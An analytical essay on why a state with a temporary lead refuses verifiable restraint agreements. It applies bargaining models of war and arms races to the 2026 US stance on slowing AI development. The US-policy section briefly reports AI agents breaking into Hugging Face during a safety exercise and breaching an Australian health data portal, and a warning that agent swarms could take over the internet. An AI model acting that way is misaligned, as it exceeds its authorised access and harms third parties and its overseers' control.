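# Why leading actors decline verifiable restraint agreements after gaining a temporary advantage

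## Why it is puzzling that a leader refuses a verifiable agreement

Rivals for military or technological power sometimes agree to limit their competition. In 1922 the leading naval powers capped their battleships, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted defences against ballistic missiles. In the past year, researchers have drafted plans to halt or pause the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such agreements are rare, and the side that is ahead has often rejected or avoided them. This seems odd, because a party whose advantage will not last would seem to gain the most from writing that advantage into a treaty while it can. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have studied versions of this refusal in wars, arms races and lawsuits.

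### Leads, agreements and verification

A lead is an advantage in capability over the nearest rival, and it is temporary if the rival will probably catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, distinguishes several things that people call a lead. The capability gap is the difference in measured performance between the two parties. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop all work and still be ahead. A leader weighing a deal cares most about catch-up time, which can be much longer than the lag because the rival may owe most of its progress to ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less and less to copy once the leader stops. In Gan's scenario, whose figures are illustrative, such a rival starts six months behind and takes twelve months to catch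 up after the leader stops.

A restraint agreement is a deal in which rivals limit or stop developing, testing, deploying or using some capability. It can set a ceiling, as the naval treaties did, or ban a whole class of weapon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the second kind, a global halt to progress toward AI systems far more capable than people. It predicts that every party will want assurance that the others are not running secret projects, and makes providing that assurance a key aim.

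Verification is how each party checks that the others keep the agreement. A United Nations panel of government experts (2007) described it as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party meets its obligations. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, breaks the process into more parts. The treaty's wording defines what counts as a violation, monitoring gathers data, and analysts use the data to work out what the other country is doing. Political leaders then decide whether that amounts to cheating and, if so, how to respond.

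No treaty guarantees that cheating will be detected. In the 1970s, US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat. The Reagan administration also wanted to catch militarily harmless violations, because unchecked Soviet cheating would do political damage. Under both standards, a party to a verifiable agreement can discover serious cheating early enough to respond.

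Outside monitoring uses satellites, radar, electronic surveillance or spies to check on a rival from beyond its territory. Diplomats call the technical part "national technical means", and countries do it with or without a treaty. Inspections take place on the rival's own soil, through visiting teams, permanent posts at factory gates or sensors at agreed sites, and they happen only where a treaty provides for them. This difference has shaped what rivals could agree on. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of the 1960s covered nuclear explosions that each superpower could locate from outside. Woolf reports that it left out underground tests partly because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would need. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that most Cold War agreements between the superpowers likewise limited only weapons that each could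 monitor by itself.

### The puzzle

Suppose a country is two years ahead of its only serious rival and expects the rival to catch up. The country's bargaining position is strongest now, because the rival has the most to fear from continued competition and the least ability to hold out for equal terms. That position weakens every month as the rival catches up.

Racing costs money. Coe and Vaynman put the world's military spending in 2016 at about 2.2% of everything the world produced. Racing may also be dangerous. In Gan's AI scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed and 27% if both first pause for a year and continue their safety research. These numbers depend on assumptions, especially that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, even a two-year pause leaves the risk at 79%. But a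 leader can doubt any of these figures and still see that racing is expensive and may be dangerous.

A deal made now could preserve the leader's advantage at lower cost than further competition. *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists advantage as one of three main reasons governments negotiate limits, along with disarmament and stability. A government seeking advantage writes stricter limits for its rival than for itself, or proposes equal limits on weapons in which the rival is stronger. The United States and Britain did the first between the world wars, when they limited Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten that each of them had.

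Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that even a side that expects to gain from a fight would gain more from a settlement that gave it the same result without the losses of fighting. Expecting to win is therefore not enough to explain why a leader refuses an agreement. An explanation also has to show what stopped the two sides from finding such a settlement. Coe and Vaynman apply the argument to arming: a government that wants superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible, so wanting superiority cannot by itself explain the refusal.

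Fear of cheating is the other obvious reason to refuse, but verification is supposed to address it. A government that allows inspections can prove that it is not building a forbidden weapon, even though it cannot easily prove that it is resolute. Coe and Vaynman point out that with enough access, neither side has to trust the other. Refusing a *verifiable* agreement is therefore harder to explain than refusing one that rests only on promises.

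### Walk-away value and settlement range

An ordinary lawsuit has the same structure. Suppose a homeowner sues a builder for $100,000. Both lawyers think she has an even chance of winning, and each side would spend $20,000 on a trial. The homeowner expects a trial to leave her with $30,000, which is half the claim minus her costs. The builder expects it to cost him $70,000, which is half the claim plus his costs. These amounts are their walk-away values, or what each expects without an agreement. Any payment between $30,000 and $70,000 leaves both better off than a trial, and this is the settlement range. Its width, $40,000, equals their combined trial costs.

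According to Shavell (2026), a legal economist, a plaintiff settles only if he expects to do better than at trial, and a defendant only if he expects to pay less. Usually some amount satisfies both. *Settlement Malpractice*, a law review article, observes that most lawsuits settle.

Fearon makes the same calculation for war. Two states must divide $100, and they can fight for all of it at even odds, which costs each of them $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better under any division that gives each more than $30.

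If one of them gains a lead that raises its chance of winning to 80%, its walk-away value rises to $60 and its rival's falls to zero. The leader can now expect between $60 and $100 from a settlement, up from between $30 and $70. The range has shifted in the leader's favour but is just as wide, so a deal is still possible. If the leader neither settles nor fights, and the odds drift back to even, the range returns to $30 to $70. Gan's formal model of an AI race is based on the same comparison between the deal and what follows a refusal.

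The arithmetic works only if the parties don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, roughly agree about the odds, and can either divide the stake or make up for an uneven division with money or concessions elsewhere. If both states in Fearon's example feel certain of victory, each will insist on at least $80 of the $100, and no division can satisfy both.

### Four forms of refusal

The simplest way to refuse an agreement is to reject an offer. Real negotiations are usually more complicated, but this is the only form of refusal in Gan's model. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, the follower accepts or declines, and if it declines, both countries race.

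A leader can also refuse by never making an offer. The United States exploded the first hydrogen bomb in 1952 without having proposed to the Soviet Union the test ban that some of its own advisers favoured. Leaders may stay silent in this way without ever deciding to. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that today's nuclear powers are not holding serious talks partly because their leaders do not feel the dangers of having no agreement. An earlier generation felt those dangers vividly only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He also gives a tactical reason, which is that a government that seems eager to negotiate may lead its rival to think it can demand political concessions in return.

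Delay is harder to recognise, because a government that wants an agreement later, on better terms, once its lead has grown, can sincerely say that it wants one. The 2025 proposal for a halt lists several strategies that others have put forward for advanced AI, including one in which a country races ahead while slowing its opponents. Supporters of that strategy may see it as a way to gain a stronger negotiating position. Weisiger describes a related calculation in Moscow, where some officials would rather hold back nuclear arms control as a bargaining chip for talks over Ukraine. However, a leader's advantage may shrink while it waits.

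Finally, a leader can propose terms it knows the rival cannot accept. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* gives the example of the talks on reducing conventional forces in Central Europe, where the Soviet Union had a massive advantage and did not want to bargain it away. Saying so would have damaged its relations with Western Europe, so Soviet negotiators insisted that each side check the limits on troops and equipment by national technical means alone. This seemed impossible at the time, and the talks made no progress for thirteen years. A leader can also demand more inspection than the rival will accept. When the United States was ahead in missiles carrying several warheads, its proposal to ban them required on-site inspections that Moscow was known to oppose.

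These forms of refusal leave different evidence. A rejected offer is usually on record, but an offer that nobody made may be mentioned only in a memorandum, if at all. A government that proposes impossible terms can look like the more willing party in its public statements. A count of rejected treaties would therefore miss many refusals.

### Why refusal does not prove a mistake

A leader may be right to refuse, because the agreement may be unsafe. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman regard this risk as the main obstacle to arms control.

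The deal may also be unenforceable. Woolf writes that during the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts opposed treaties with the Soviet Union no matter how good the monitoring was. They expected the United States to detect violations and then do nothing, because it would lack either the military means or the political will. Whether or not they were right about American resolve, their logic was sound, because detection protects a party only if it can and will respond before the other side's cheating becomes decisive.

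The rival may have refused too, in which case no agreement was possible. A historian who finds one government's refusal in the archives still has to ask how the other would have answered, and often can't find out. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that the scarcity of Soviet documents makes it hard to judge even the negotiations that did take place.

A bad result is different from a bad decision, and lawsuits can help distinguish them in a way that diplomatic history cannot, because rejected settlement proposals can be compared with the eventual awards. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) made this comparison in 2,054 cases that went to arbitration or trial after the parties rejected each other's proposals, and found frequent errors. According to *More Than a Feelin'* (2015), which reports the results, 61% of the plaintiffs who passed up an offer were awarded less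 than they had turned down, by $43,100 on average.

The percentage alone does not show that plaintiffs were wrong to refuse. If the remaining 39% beat their offers by more than about $67,000 on average, plaintiffs as a group gained by refusing, before legal costs. A single plaintiff who took a good gamble and lost did not make a mistake. With two thousand cases, a researcher can at least check whether the gambles paid off overall. Each refused arms agreement happened only once, so any claim that the leader made a mistake has to be based on what the leader knew at the time, what terms were achievable and what the rival would have signed.

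### Possible causes

Fearon argues that rational states fail to reach bargains mainly because each side has private information and reason to misrepresent it, or because of commitment problems, in which a party would later have an incentive to break the deal. He finds a third explanation, that the parties cannot divide what is at stake, less convincing. Powell (2006) starts from the same list. When a party with a temporary lead refuses an agreement, the possible causes include a very large prize for winning, promises that may not outlast the lead, a wrong estimate of how long the lead will last, overconfidence, inspections that expose secrets, and offers designed to fail. A single refusal can have more than one of these causes.

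## The leader's choice between a race and a deal

A race for a dangerous technology offers a prize for winning, but unlike a lawsuit, it can also end in a disaster that harms both sides. The value the leader places on refusing a deal has to include both the prize and the possible disaster.

### The value of racing

Suppose two countries are racing for a prize worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser. The leader's walk-away value is:

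(1 − d)pV − dD − c

Here d is the chance of a disaster that hurts both sides, D is what each side would lose in one, and c is what each spends on the race. If no disaster happens, the leader wins with probability p. The first term is therefore the value of the leader's chance at the prize, and the other two subtract the expected loss from a disaster and the spending on the race. The follower's walk-away value has the same formula, with 1 − p in place of p.

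Let V and D both be 100 and c be 5. If both sides believe that the leader has a 70% chance of winning and that the chance of disaster is 20%, the leader's chance at the prize is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56. Subtracting 20 for the risk of disaster and 5 for the cost leaves 31. The follower's chance at the prize is worth 24, and the same deductions leave it with −1, so it would rather give up the prize than race for it. An agreement that avoids the race and its dangers and divides the 100 between them suits both as long as the leader gets at least 31.

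When the two sides agree about the odds and the danger, the race wastes dV + 2dD + 2c on average. This is the prize that nobody wins if there is a disaster, plus both sides' losses and both sides' costs. In the example, the total is 20 + 40 + 10 = 70, which the two sides can gain between them by settling. The total does not depend on the leader's chance of winning, so a bigger lead shifts the settlement range without narrowing it.

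The table shows what happens when the leader becomes more confident, with V, D and c unchanged.

| Leader's estimate of its own chance | Follower's estimate of its own chance | Chance of disaster, according to both | Leader's minimum | Follower's minimum | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 20% | 31 | −1 | Yes |
| 95% | 5% | 2% | 86 | −2 | Yes |
| 95% | 50% | 2% | 86 | 42 | No |
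| 95% | 50% | 20% | 51 | 15 | Yes |

A leader that is 95% sure of winning and sees little danger demands about 86 of the 100. If the follower agrees that it has almost no chance, it will accept the remaining 14. But if the follower thinks its chances are even, it demands 42, and no division of 100 can satisfy both demands because they add up to 128.

One side's confidence in winning therefore prevents a deal only if its rival is also confident and both think racing is fairly safe. If the leader puts its own chance of winning at 95% and the follower puts its own at 50%, a deal becomes possible once both think the chance of disaster is above about 10%.

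Two sides that disagree only about how dangerous the race is can still reach a deal. If they agree on who is likely to win, neither will demand more than its expected share of the prize minus its costs of racing, however safe it thinks the race is. A leader that dismisses the danger will demand more and leave less to bargain over, but some division of the prize will still be acceptable to both.

### Why a costly race needs a special explanation

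Fearon's 1995 argument applies to races as well as wars. If a race wastes 70 out of a possible 100, the leader's hope of winning cannot by itself explain why the two sides did not settle. In the case where no deal works, the question is why the two sides' estimates add up to 145%, since rivals with the same information should reach similar estimates. Fearon's answer was that each side has private information it cannot credibly share, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. A country could prove its strength by showing its rival the evidence, but this may reveal the secret that makes it strong. Leaders may also be overconfident for psychological reasons.

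Kydd (2000), in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, modelled the hawks' view of arms races, in which the two sides want incompatible things and arm to get their way. The view more common among doves is that both sides would be content with mutual restraint and arm mainly because each fears that the other will not keep to it. In Kydd's model, states bargain over a disputed issue and can build weapons to improve their position, but they are unsure how heavy a burden the other can bear. If they knew, they would settle on terms that reflected the likely result of the race and avoid the expense. They race because they do not know, and because a state that could not keep up has reason to pretend that it can.

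Kydd accepts the hawks' view of what the rivals want, and agreements still make sense in his model. A hawk should want to sign a treaty that gives the rival no more than it could have won by racing, and refuse one that gives it more.

Uncertainty about the rival can still lead a sensible hawk into a race. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and both sides give the leader a 70% chance of winning and put the chance of disaster at 2%. The leader does not know whether the follower is strong, with a racing cost of 5, or weak, with a cost of 25. A strong follower will insist on about 22, while a weak one will accept about 2. If the leader offers 23, it is sure of an agreement and keeps 77. If it offers 3, it keeps 97 when the follower is weak but ends up in a race worth about 62 when the follower is strong. The low offer is the better gamble if the leader thinks the follower is more than about 44%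 likely to be weak. If the follower turns out to be strong, the two sides run a race that leaves both worse off than the higher offer would have, although neither made a mistake.

### When the prize cannot be divided

All of these examples assume that the two sides can share the prize in any proportion, but command of a decisive technology may not be as easy to divide as markets or money. If only one country can have it, neither side will give it up. Racing is worth about 62 to the leader with a 70% chance of winning and a 2% risk of disaster, and about 22 to the follower, while giving up is worth nothing.

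A side payment would solve this. The leader takes the technology and gives the follower something else worth between 22 and 38, such as money, territory or trade concessions, and both do better than by racing. They could also draw lots. A draw that gives the leader a 70% chance of the whole prize is worth 70 to the leader and 30 to the follower, and it avoids the costs and possible disaster of a race. Fearon mentioned both remedies, partly explaining why he doubted that indivisible stakes cause many wars.

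Powell extended the argument in 2006. He reasoned that if drawing lots is better for both sides than fighting, the real obstacle is a commitment problem, not the indivisible prize. Nothing stops the loser of the draw from going back to fighting.

Some leaders believe the technology will decide everything that comes afterwards. Such a prize is harder to bargain over than an ordinary indivisible one, because the country that wins it could stop making the promised payments, or take them back, and the loser would be too weak to object. The leader would therefore have to pay in full at the start, and the follower might then spend the money on catching up.

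When the prize is very large, even a small disagreement about each side's chances can prevent a deal. With a prize of 100 and a 2% chance of disaster, the two sides' estimates of their own chances can add up to about 116% before a deal becomes impossible. If the prize is worth 1,000 and the losses and costs stay the same, the limit falls to about 103%, because the waste from racing is small compared with the prize. If the disaster is also ten times as bad, the limit rises to about 107%.

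The other possible answer is shared control, in which the two countries build the technology together so that neither has to fear the other will use it alone. Equal control would give each side 50. A leader with a 70% chance of winning would prefer that to racing only if it thought the chance of disaster was above about 9%. For a leader with a 95% chance of winning, the threshold rises to about 21%. A confident leader might ask for a larger share instead, but 70% of the votes in a joint project may give it full control, since a majority can decide every question. The follower would need a veto over the most important decisions and some way to keep it. Side payments and shared control both address the problem that the prize can't be divided, but they rely on promises that the stronger side might later break.

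### The US government's position on AI

The United States government cites its lead in AI as a reason not to slow down. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025 and told his agencies to plan how to keep America dominant. Six months later, *America's AI Action Plan* set out how to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny. An order in June 2026 let companies decide whether the government would review their new models.

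The government imposes some restrictions itself. In the same month, Garekar reports, it banned two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole AI industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. The heads of several rival companies supported him. Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", as AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported.

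He was more explicit on 26 September, the day after a state visit by Chinese President Xi Jinping. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a reprinted Al Jazeera report, quotes him as telling journalists that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said he would rather not integrate with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

On 19 November, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) countries in Shenzhen that his government would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He also called AI "almost completely good" and said that its bad elements needed careful management. Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* gives the phrase as "robust regulation", but The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',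 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also has "globalist". The wording matters because an objection to globalist regulation could leave room for a treaty between two governments. In every version, however, Trump went on to reject anything that would control or stifle the technology, which would seem to cover a treaty as well.

These statements bear on every term in the walk-away formula. Trump thinks the United States is likely to win, the prize is enormous and the danger is small. The table shows that none of these beliefs alone rules out a deal. But his view of the cost of racing is a bigger obstacle. Fearon's argument depends on conflict being wasteful, whereas an AI race also creates products that people pay for. Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was bringing extraordinary prosperity and growth.

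If racing earns each side 5 instead of costing it 5, c becomes −5. Suppose both sides agree that the leader has a 95% chance of winning and that the chance of disaster is 2%. The leader now demands about 96 and the follower about 8, which is more than the 100 available, so no deal is possible even though they agree on both probabilities. With the other numbers unchanged, a deal becomes possible only if both put the chance of disaster above about 3%. For a government that sees AI development as a source of growth, the main question is therefore how dangerous the race is, which Trump and Amodei disagree about. An agreement that restricted only the most advanced systems, and let companies keep selling existing ones, would give up less of the income from racing.

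### What China and others offered

The United States could not have refused a verified limit on AI unless someone had offered one. In September 2026, the United States and China held what Chinese officials called their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials were negotiating over tariffs, so the talks would have been a good setting for trading economic concessions for limits on AI. Neither government reported such an offer.

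During Xi's visit, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject.

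A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it would not limit what either country builds. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power grid in the other, the first country's government could explain that nobody had ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents.

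Chinese officials made broader proposals in public, though none of them amounted to a verified slowdown:

- In July, Xi encouraged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build up their abilities, according to The Daily Jagran.
- On 28 September, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported.
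- On 23 October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, suggested that the two countries discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

The most detailed list of topics came from Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese media account that had spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators. Its piece *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk and on rules for reporting incidents, including what should happen if a government fails to report one. It also proposed including more countries. Such rules could later help with a restraint agreement, because governments cannot limit dangerous systems until they agree on which systems are dangerous.

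American officials had similarly modest aims. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

After Trump and Xi discussed the military use of AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is the closest the two leaders came to a restraint agreement, but it is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included it. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but named no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of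 military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a wider agreement on AI safety, but the VOA and TechRadar articles do not mention one.

The leaders' meeting was separate from their governments' planned dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date for the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as upcoming. These reports show that the two governments had scheduled the dialogue, but not that it took place.

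Others did ask for restraint, but none of them could promise that China would accept limits. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged governments to adopt guardrails. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Amodei wanted democratic governments to coordinate their safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China.

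The United States therefore refused mostly by not offering a verified limit, and Trump said publicly that he did not want one. China did not offer one either, so its government may have been just as unwilling.

### The government's reasons and the replies to them

The government's main argument is that slowing down would help China. Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, accepted that AI needs some guardrails but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security. This is a strong argument against slowing down unilaterally. If China kept going, the United States would give up part of its lead and still face the danger from Chinese systems. It would also be a good reason to reject a treaty nobody could verify.

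The argument is weaker against a mutual limit that both sides can check. Amodei did not ask the United States to stop alone. Trump's remark about not opening up to a rival is mainly about sharing technology, and two countries can limit what they build without sharing their designs. Inspections might still reveal some of what the leader wants to protect, so some of the worry remains.

A second argument is that winning makes the world safer. Bessent said that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar. A lead could help, for instance if the most advanced defences can stop attacks by less advanced systems, but it does not protect a country from accidents with its own technology. VOA described two such cases in 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face,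 a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal. A long lead might give the United States time to slow down before the most dangerous stage, but only if its government were willing to use the lead that way.

Trump and his allies also doubt the people who warn about the danger. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer competitors. He added that AI companies could face expensive lawsuits if their products caused serious damage, so their wish to slow down was not purely altruistic. Both are fair reasons to look at what a company would gain from its proposals. But Trump said that strict regulation would bankrupt the same companies, and the same rules could hardly both protect and ruin them. Knowing a company's motives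 also does little to show whether its warning is true.

Sacks told companies that were worried about their own models to slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. Amodei held that one company acting alone would not be enough. The formula supports Amodei on this point, at least when competitors also pose a danger, because a company that stops alone gives up its chance at the prize and removes only its own part of the risk.

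Finally, the government objects to foreign control. Hindustan Times reported Trump's view that American innovation should not be subject to it. China's proposal for a central United Nations role would give other governments a say over American companies, which a leader has reason to resist. But a restraint agreement does not need a world regulator. In their Cold War arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits directly with each other.

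China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of a different inconsistency, calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. The two policies are consistent under the hawks' view of arms races. Restricting chips makes racing more expensive for the follower and lowers its chance of winning, so it should accept worse terms. But this works only if the follower believes it cannot make up the loss. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy because they were trying to develop their own. He added that they were probably many years behind, but the companies may expect to catch up sooner.

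The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks. Chan still thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If McGuire is right, confidence on both sides is an obstacle, because the Chinese government also expects too much from the race to accept the terms that a confident leader would offer. Public statements cannot show what either government really expects, since a government that wants good terms will claim to be winning whatever it believes.

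## Promises that may not outlast the lead

Rivals can fail to settle even when they agree about the odds and the danger and keep no secrets from each other. One reason is the commitment problem, in which one side will later have the power and incentive to break a promise that would benefit both today.

### Fears on both sides

The leader worries about what will happen once the follower catches up. Suppose the follower agrees to take a fifth of the income from a new technology for as long as the technology lasts. Ten years later it is as strong as the leader, and it demands half. The leader foresees this, so it gives the original promise little weight, even though the follower may be sincere when making it. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, the rising side would like to offer a guarantee and the declining side would like to accept one, but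 both know that it would be worthless later.

The follower also worries about the years before it catches up. If it stops its programme, it stays weak while the leader remains strong. The leader could use that time to demand further concessions, or secretly continue its own work until the follower has no hope of competing. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, either side may act in bad faith. The inspected state may arm in secret, and the inspecting state may abandon the deal if it has to offer too much in return for compliance.

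### Powell's condition

Political scientists now generally treat war as a failure of bargaining, and Lake and Wan (2025) note in *Paradigm Shift* that this view has displaced the older one in widely used textbooks. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how much power has to shift before bargaining fails. In his model, two rivals share an income that arrives every period, and neither can commit to a future division. Either can start a conflict, which destroys some of the income but gives the winner the rest permanently. Each side's chance of winning changes over time. For a leader in technology, the conflict could be an attack or an all-out race for a decisive capability.

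Suppose the income is 100 per period and the discount factor is 0.9, so both sides value next period's income at 90% of the same income now. The whole stream is then worth 1,000 today. Conflict costs each side 100. A leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect 0.8 × 1,000 − 100 = 700 from conflict, and the follower can expect 100. Peace would save the two sides a combined 200.

If the leader's chance of winning will fall to 50% next period, the follower will then accept no less than the 400 it could get from conflict. The most it can credibly offer today is all of this period's income and everything above 400 afterwards, which is worth 100 + 0.9 × 600 = 640 to the leader. The leader refuses because conflict now is worth 700. The follower would promise a deal worth 800 to the leader, since the remaining 200 is twice what it can expect from conflict now, but it would break that promise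 as soon as the odds were even.

The table compares this with a smaller shift and with no shift at all.

| Leader's chance of winning next period | What the follower could then get from conflict | Most the follower can credibly offer now | Leader's value from conflict now | Does the leader settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 640 | 700 | No |
| 70% | 200 | 820 | 700 | Yes |
| 80% | 100 | 910 | 700 | Yes |

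In general, bargaining fails when

δF′ − F > T − (L + F)

Here T is the total value of the income, δ is the discount factor, L and F are what the leader and the follower can each get from conflict now, and F′ is what the follower can get from conflict next period. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is the value of peace to the two actors together. If the leader's chance of winning falls to 50%, the shift is 0.9 × 400 − 100 = 260, which is more than 200. If it falls to 70%, the shift is only 80. In this example, the leader refuses if it expects its chance to fall by more than about 23 percentage points before the next period.

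The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Suppose the leader's chance of winning falls from 80% to 50% over three periods instead of one. The follower can hand over the entire income for three periods and then leave the leader with a stream worth 600. This offer is worth about 708 to the leader today, slightly more than conflict, so a deal is possible.

The condition does not depend on either side being unsure about the other. Powell thought this an advantage, because some governments refuse to settle after they learn what their rival wants. During the 1930s, Britain made repeated concessions while uncertain about Hitler's aims. By the summer of 1939, it had learned enough to be convinced that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, better information should have brought the two sides closer. Powell accepted that uncertainty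 still affected the timing, since Hitler would probably not have pressed Poland that spring if he had known that Britain would fight.

### What a verified freeze changes

Now suppose the two sides agree to a freeze that keeps the leader's chance at 80%, and inspectors can confirm that both are complying. The follower gains no new bargaining power, so it has no reason to demand new terms. A deal can be worth at most 900 to the leader, slightly less than the 910 the formula allows, because the follower can already get 100 from conflict today and will not accept less. The leader still gains up to 200 by signing.

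Monteiro and Alexandre Debs reached a similar result for preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises their argument that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment and rarely from economic growth. If a rival can see the investment, it will attack before the new weapons are ready. A state that knows this does not invest, and peace holds. Their theory therefore supports verification, although the peace it describes rests on a threat to attack.

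A leader may gain from signing a freeze it does not fully trust. Suppose the freeze could collapse in any period, immediately cutting the leader's chance to 50%. If the follower lets the leader take all the income while the freeze lasts, the leader should sign as long as the freeze has at least a two-in-three chance of surviving each period, which at the minimum means it lasts three periods on average. The commitment problem therefore explains a refusal only if the leader expects the freeze to fail fairly soon.

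The follower also has to want the freeze. If it believes the leader will otherwise start a conflict, a deal that gives it slightly more than 100 is attractive. But if it thinks the leader will do nothing, it can wait one period and then expect at least 400, which is worth 360 today, so it will turn down any freeze that gives it less than 360. A leader that is plainly unwilling to use its advantage can still get a deal, but on worse terms.

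### Bargaining over power itself

A freeze is one way for rivals to bargain over their future strength as well as money or territory. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why rising states do not do this more often. In his model, two states divide a territory in each of two periods, along with the military resources that decide who would win a war. They never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise be, because the rising state can give up enough of its resources to make its promise believable. He concluded that a shift in power between two states cannot cause a war unless something prevents them from bargaining over power.

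One of Chadefaux's historical examples is the French minister Choiseul, who rebuilt France's navy in the eighteenth century but kept it at two-thirds the size of Britain's. A larger fleet might have provoked the British to attack before it was finished. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record suggests, since a government that expects to alarm a stronger rival may never order the ships, leaving nothing to negotiate.

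He also found several reasons why the method can fail. One is that knowledge, training and morale are hard to give away. He thought this a minor difficulty, because such qualities mostly make material forces more effective, and states can limit those forces. That is reasonable for armies and fleets, but less convincing for a weapon whose design is the hardest part to obtain.

Some capabilities are also gained in one large step, such as a country's first nuclear weapon. A rising state alarms its rival if it takes that step, but if it holds back, it may be left too weak and need guarantees of its own.

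Wealth poses a different problem because countries want it for its own sake and can also turn it into weapons. Chadefaux doubted that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours.

Even a follower that can limit its power may decide that it would have to give up too much. A government that cares mostly about the present will not make large concessions now for a better position later. Chadefaux showed that bargaining can break down when the two sides differ in patience, but he acknowledged that nobody can readily measure patience. A country with several rivals has another reason not to make concessions, because any weapons it gives up to satisfy one rival will also be unavailable against the others.

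Finally, a government can promise only what its successors and supporters will accept. When the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval treaty in London in 1930, many right-wing politicians and army officers regarded it as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Powell modelled a related problem inside the stronger country. If winning a conflict would help the ruling party stay in power, it may prefer conflict to a settlement that would make the country as a whole better off, because its domestic opponents cannot credibly promise to compensate it after they take office.

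### Gains that carry over into the future

Settling also means giving up the chance to win for good. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, studied rivals for whom doing better today makes it easier to do better tomorrow. Both would gain in the short run from a peaceful division. But the winner of a conflict gets a lasting advantage that grows over time, and this can outweigh the losses from fighting even when both sides are rational and fully informed.

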